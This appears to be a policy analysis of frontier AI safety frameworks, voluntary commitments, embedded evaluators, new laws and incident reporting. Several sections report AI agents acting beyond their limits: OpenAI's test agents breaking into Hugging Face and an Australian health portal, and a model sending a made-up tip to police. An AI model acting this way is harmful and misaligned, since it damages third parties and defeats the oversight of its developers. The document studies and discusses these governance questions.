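METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of a safety framework to 2023, when METR proposed it and the first company tried it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs in the first days of February 2025, just as the Seoul deadline arrived. Other pressures explain that timing much less well, so it is some of the best evidence that an AI summit changed what companies did.

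### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a good framework and ignore it when a release is late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, reported that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey, which xAI didn't answer.

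Seven experts graded the frameworks for the Index. Anthropic got the highest mark, a B-, and xAI got a D. The experts' criticisms concern the moment when a framework would have to stop a release:

- At xAI, no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.
- At OpenAI, the leadership could overrule the internal safety group.
- At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

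The panel included well-known critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell, so a friendlier panel might have given higher grades. Still, a framework that doesn't specify who can stop a release is weak by any standard. Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul but got the same D- for its safety framework as Alibaba, which had not signed.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has released a model that crossed the company's own threshold, because the company runs the tests and judges the results. The Future of Life Institute offers some evidence of restraint. It notes that in the first half of 2026 companies judged some new systems too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and it describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. However, restricting a release is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than abandoning a model, and only abandoning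 one would fully test what the companies promised in Seoul.

Chinese companies have mostly made their promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They pledged to assess models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. A foreign government can learn even less from these promises than from the ones made in Seoul.

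### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored one point for each indicator if its own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 provided enough evidence.

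The average score was 53%, or about 16 out of 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. They may have done more than the other companies, or they may just have had more staff to write about what they did.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A company could earn up to one point on each of three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The 16 companies averaged 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven scored zero, so Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, out of a possible 15.

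The 17% is better read as a measure of how much the public could check, and these figures do not show that eleven companies left their models unprotected. Wang and colleagues counted a lack of public disclosure as failure, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. A company with excellent security may withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also built few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

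The wording also gave companies leeway. The seven that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, so a new model no more powerful than GPT-4 was not covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best each company had already made.

The study's evidence ends before the Paris deadline, before several companies published their safety frameworks and before most of the laws that now cover the same ground. Its advice is less dated. Wang and colleagues want future promises to specify what would count as proof that they were kept, and suggest that companies report on each promise after six months. They also want companies to say what they changed because of a promise, which would help show whether a forum had any effect.

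### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

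A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may reach the same capabilities first, leaving the world no safer. But the new condition removes the pledge when rivals are close. That is when a promise to pause matters most and is hardest to keep, since a company with a long lead loses little by waiting.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Companies can also revise their promises easily. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to the end of 2025, and five more between February and November 2026.

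It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. The promise made no exception for competition, but the text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic announced its change openly. It can claim to have followed the text, but governments can rely on the promise much less than they could when it was made.

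Some of the same companies now say they would accept a joint pause. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that each could verify. None of them defined what would trigger the pause or end it. These conditions may be an excuse for doing nothing, but a company cannot arrange them alone, and an agreement between governments could provide them.

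### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies made a new promise after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. These "embedded evaluators" would have roughly an employee's access. Unlike testers who get only a finished model, they could look at how a model behaved halfway through training or ask an engineer why the company had dismissed a warning.

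Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to have no other significant business with the company they examine. They also wanted companies to use several organisations with different expertise.

Anthropic's first choice did not meet that last condition. The company named Accenture, a consulting firm it had run a joint business group with since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay for the work. Accenture may still do the work well, but it would risk a valuable partnership by publishing a damaging report. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding and access are unsettled, and is discussing trials with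 nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI announced its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. It chose four specialist organisations and gave each different terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they can speak to |
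| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than it had proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

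This access includes models that OpenAI has not released, but it is narrower than what employees get. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply. The company said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

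The rules on publication are more encouraging. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That gives readers some idea of what is missing from a report, which the unchecked Hiroshima reports did not.

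Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and the work they plan, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a weaker promise, the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's.

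The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, giving evaluators a list of approved interviewees will not be enough.

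### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has four layers:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
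2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor who checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who review the audits and see that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because outsiders would check whether a company's controls work. But its published summaries describe no threshold at which a company must stop, so a company could pass every audit while building a model that the Seoul commitments would have required it to abandon.

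Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. The companies hire their own auditors, as companies do in finance, but in finance the law sets standards for the audit and punishes an auditor who helps hide a fraud.

The accord also lacked dates at first, but officials and the companies set some at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold the first board review by that January date. The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether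 the auditor had enough access to find problems. The experience of OpenAI's evaluators shows how much depends on that access.

### How promises became law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some governments now require them.

| Law | What large developers must do | What the authorities can penalise | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents; following the code of practice is one way to show this | Failure to meet the Act's duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
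| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework, and false statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and apply a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Failure to publish or report, and false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

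The EU's rules go furthest because regulators can judge whether a company's measures are good enough. Under the code of practice, a company's framework must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that does not sign the code must prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which declined to sign, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

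California mainly enforces the promises a company makes in its own framework. If a company writes that it will test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the state can take it to court. If the promise is vague or missing, the state has much less to enforce. A company can also change its framework, so long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law penalises a broken promise more readily than a weak one, lawyers have a reason to keep promises modest.

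Companies can also put their ambitious promises in a separate document from the one they write to comply with the law. Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and EU laws, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. California may not be able to use SB 53 to enforce a pledge that appears only in the scaling policy.

The American fines are small. If the four largest American AI companies spend the nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that Kratsios said they planned for 2026, each will spend a million dollars about every three minutes on average. A lawsuit may worry them more, because it brings publicity and can force them to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

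Older laws can also give voluntary promises some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It is now investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safety promise and ignores it could face the same charge, even if no AI law requires the promise.

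### Do voluntary promises prepare for law or delay it?

People who think voluntary promises prepare the way for law can point to the order of events. Anthropic tried out a safety framework in 2023, sixteen companies promised to publish one in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the EU's code and laws in California and New York all used the same idea. Legislators could require a document that the leading companies had already written, so those companies could hardly claim that compliance was impossible. The companies that signed the White House commitments had said they would follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

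The laws came after the promises, but the promises didn't necessarily cause them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these promises, so the promises can only have influenced its details. In California, the promises may have made the law milder. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly independent audits and a way to shut a model down. The law he signed a year later mostly requires companies to write, publish and follow frameworks, which the largest companies were already doing.

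The White House accord is the best evidence for the opposite view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the same day the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration that does not want a law can present the accord as proof that it has acted. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is doing a lot when it has changed nothing.

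The accord probably did not prevent a federal law, though, because the administration opposed one before the companies signed. It might even lead to one, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. On the evidence so far, legislators who already want a law use voluntary promises to decide what to put in it, and reluctant governments use them as a reason to wait.

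What happens to the state laws will be a good test. Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not override them, since that generally takes an act of Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a White House plan for Congress to override them without creating a new regulator. If Congress agreed and left only the accord in place, American developers would no longer face the fines that back the state laws, because the accord's promises carry none. If Congress also made the accord's independent audits compulsory, the federal rules would be stronger in that respect than California's, which do not require an audit.

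## Whether forums can keep pace with AI

Congress could take years to decide whether to make audits compulsory, and an international forum has more governments to satisfy. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a forum that meets once a year may discuss systems that are already out of date. According to UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN Panel's first report, the chance to set up effective global governance may not last long.

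### From decision to result

The table shows how long four forums took to get from a decision to the first result.

| Forum | Decision | First result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | November 2023: governments commission it at Bletchley | May 2024: interim version | 6 months (14 to the full edition) |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024: companies promise to publish safety frameworks | February 2025: the deadline, which many companies met | 9 months |
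| Hiroshima reporting framework | March 2024: G7 ministers commit to a way of monitoring the code | Spring 2025: first company reports | About 13 months |
| UN Dialogue | September 2024: the Global Digital Compact | July 2026: first session | About 21 months |

Much of the difference comes from how many parties had to agree. Britain alone decided how to produce the Safety Report, and each company that signed in Seoul could write its framework without anyone else's approval. But all 193 UN members had to agree on how the Dialogue would work.

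Some of the UN's delay happens only once. The UN took 17 months to appoint its Panel, which then reported within four months of its first meeting. The second Dialogue will follow ten months after the first. The 21 months are therefore better evidence of how slowly the UN creates a body than of how fast that body can work.

### Doublings in task length

The UN Panel reported that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need.

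- From the Global Digital Compact to the first UN Dialogue took about 21 months. That is 21 ÷ 7 = 3 doublings at the slower rate and 21 ÷ 4, or a little over 5, at the faster one.
- From the New Delhi summit to the Geneva summit will take 16 months. That is 16 ÷ 7, or a little over 2 doublings, at the slower rate and 16 ÷ 4 = 4 at the faster one.

Three to five doublings make a task 8 to 32 times as long, so an agent that could manage one hour's work when governments agreed on the Compact could manage between a working day's and most of a working week's work by the first Dialogue. The second calculation assumes the trend continues until June 2027, which nobody can know.

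Risk does not double on the same schedule. As Tanner and colleagues note, the Panel's figure is for software tasks, and someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials and laboratory skills. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that risk depends on an agent's credentials, tools and network connection as well as on the model. A weak agent with an administrator's password may be more dangerous than a strong agent without one. Better agents also help defenders, such as Mozilla, which used them to find bugs.

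But risk can also rise faster than task length. Suppose that breaking into a certain network would take a skilled person 30 hours. Doubling the length of the tasks an agent can do from two hours to four would still leave it far from able to break in, but doubling it from 20 hours to 40 might let it succeed. The measure also describes only one agent at a time, while about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the largest incident of 2026.

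Some agreements stay relevant longer than the AI systems they were written for. In Seoul, ministers agreed on a description of a system that could escape human oversight, and it still fitted the events of July 2026, roughly four to six doublings later. An annual meeting can agree on a description like that, but it is much less suited to deciding what to do about a particular model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

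The first UN Dialogue closed on 7 July 2026. Four days later, agents that OpenAI was testing began a three-day break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The table shows days from the end of the break-in on 13 July.

| Date | Days after | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 3 | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | 7 | OpenAI | Found that its own agents were probably responsible |
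| 26 August | 44 | OpenAI and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research | Published their investigations |
| 21 September | 70 | UN Panel | Published a brief on the incident |
| 21 September | 70 | 22 countries | Adopted a declaration on human control of AI |
| 23 September | 72 | UN Security Council | Heard from company heads and scientists |
| 25 September | 74 | United States and China | Announced a channel for AI incidents |
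| 9 October | 88 | White House | Told developers to disclose incidents immediately |
| 15 December | 155 | UN General Assembly | Due to hold an informal meeting on AI |
| 3 May 2027 | 294 | UN Dialogue | Due to meet again |
| 21 June 2027 | 343 | Geneva summit | Due to open |

The two companies acted within a week, while governments and the UN took more than two months. Several of the September entries fell in the week when world leaders gather in New York every year, so their timing probably depended as much on the calendar as on the incident.

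In other cases the companies were much slower. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at the country's health portal 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. An Australian review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police.

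IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on a larger sample of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, examined the incidents and found that the median time from an agent's first such action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and the sample excludes undisclosed incidents. Even so, in a typical case, a forum able to meet overnight would have started ten weeks late because it would not have known about the incident.

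### What national authorities did

California and the EU already had incident-reporting laws, but the Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in both. Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers.

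*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government responded in October after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. A TechRadar contributor who co-founded the security company Mitiga objected that these practices were written for the laboratories and gave little help to the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

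The word "must" had little legal or institutional backing. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (What an AI safety channel should include) that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that the Force is not a regulator. They add that the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has almost $90 million. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

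Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, wants earlier warnings, according to Biometric Update. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator when a model has serious hacking ability that could exploit foreseeable weaknesses, without waiting for an incident. That would give governments time to prepare, though they would still depend on the developer's judgement of its own model.

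### The Security Council and the incident channel

The Security Council can meet at short notice and can bind states, which neither the summits nor the UN Dialogue can do. It discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who told members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

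Two of the company heads asked for better incident reporting. Amodei wanted international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents, common standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, called for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He also thought frightening stories were a poor basis for decisions, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

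*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that governments were divided. France wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to develop their own expertise and share good practice.

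The American objection would probably stop the Council from creating an agency with power over developers, since the United States has a veto. But it doesn't rule out a reporting system, because a government can tell others about an incident without letting them regulate its companies. The United States was already proposing such a system to China. Scott Bessent had announced the proposal three days before the Council met, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

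The two governments agreed on the channel by the end of that week, but as of 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Did the other forums have a procedure?

There is no sign that the summits, the OECD or the UN Dialogue had a working procedure for an event like this. Between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, a government that wanted to raise the alarm had no summit office to contact, and the UN Dialogue had just finished its only session of the year.

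The OECD came closest. Besides its media monitor, it has a common scheme for classifying incidents, and participants in the Brookings discussion described efforts to get more organisations to use it. The scheme helps people compare incidents afterwards, but it does not warn anyone during one. At Évian, less than a month before the break-in, G7 leaders had also discussed sharing information about incidents.

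Private arrangements may exist, and officials may have called people they had met at these forums. If so, they have not said so publicly.

The UN Panel could act between meetings because its members were already in place and could choose new subjects for their briefs. Its brief on the incident found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents. The Panel could not order an investigation, but it gave every government an assessment two days before the Security Council met.

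The 22 countries went further in a declaration led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They called for states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Such a body could meet in response to events instead of waiting for an annual date, but exploring the idea doesn't commit anyone to building it.

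### Does slow work make fast responses possible?

Defenders of slow forums reply that governments can't respond quickly unless they already know whom to call and what counts as an incident. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, similarly told The Straits Times that the substance of the US-China talks would come only once the two sides trusted each other.

The case that forums can keep pace is strongest on definitions. California's reporting rules draw partly on the Safety Report, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. California and New York have also worked together on defining an AI incident. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their channel in a hurry, and it lacks this groundwork. But a definition written in advance can miss the first serious case, as California's threshold did.

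Scientists have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. The UN Panel's brief uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Safety Report uses it only when people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI regained control of its agents, so the Hugging Face break-in could meet the first definition but not the second. A government deciding when to send an alert would need to know which definition applied.

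The argument about relations is weaker, because Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel after a two-year gap in their official AI talks. Shared fear may have done more than regular contact to bring about that agreement.

Slowness was not always the forums' problem. At the New Delhi summit in February, Bengio named agents that run for long periods with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Governments left this warning out of their declaration, though they received it almost five months before the break-in.

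### What would settle the question

The next cross-border AI incident will be the best evidence of whether forums can keep pace, if the governments involved publish a timeline. It should show when the developer noticed the incident, when it told the victim's government, and whether officials relied on a definition or a contact that came from a forum. If they did, the forums' slow work will have been useful, but it will be much harder to defend if officials relied only on national law and the company's goodwill.

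Manifold's figure of 70 days can serve as the baseline for a second test. If the delay shrinks after the American reporting process begins but before the UN Dialogue and the Geneva summit meet in 2027, national action will deserve most of the credit. If it shrinks only after governments adopt a common definition, that would be evidence that the forums helped, especially if it shrinks more in the countries that adopted the definition.

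Without waiting for an accident, the United States and China could send each other a practice alert, time the reply and publish the result.
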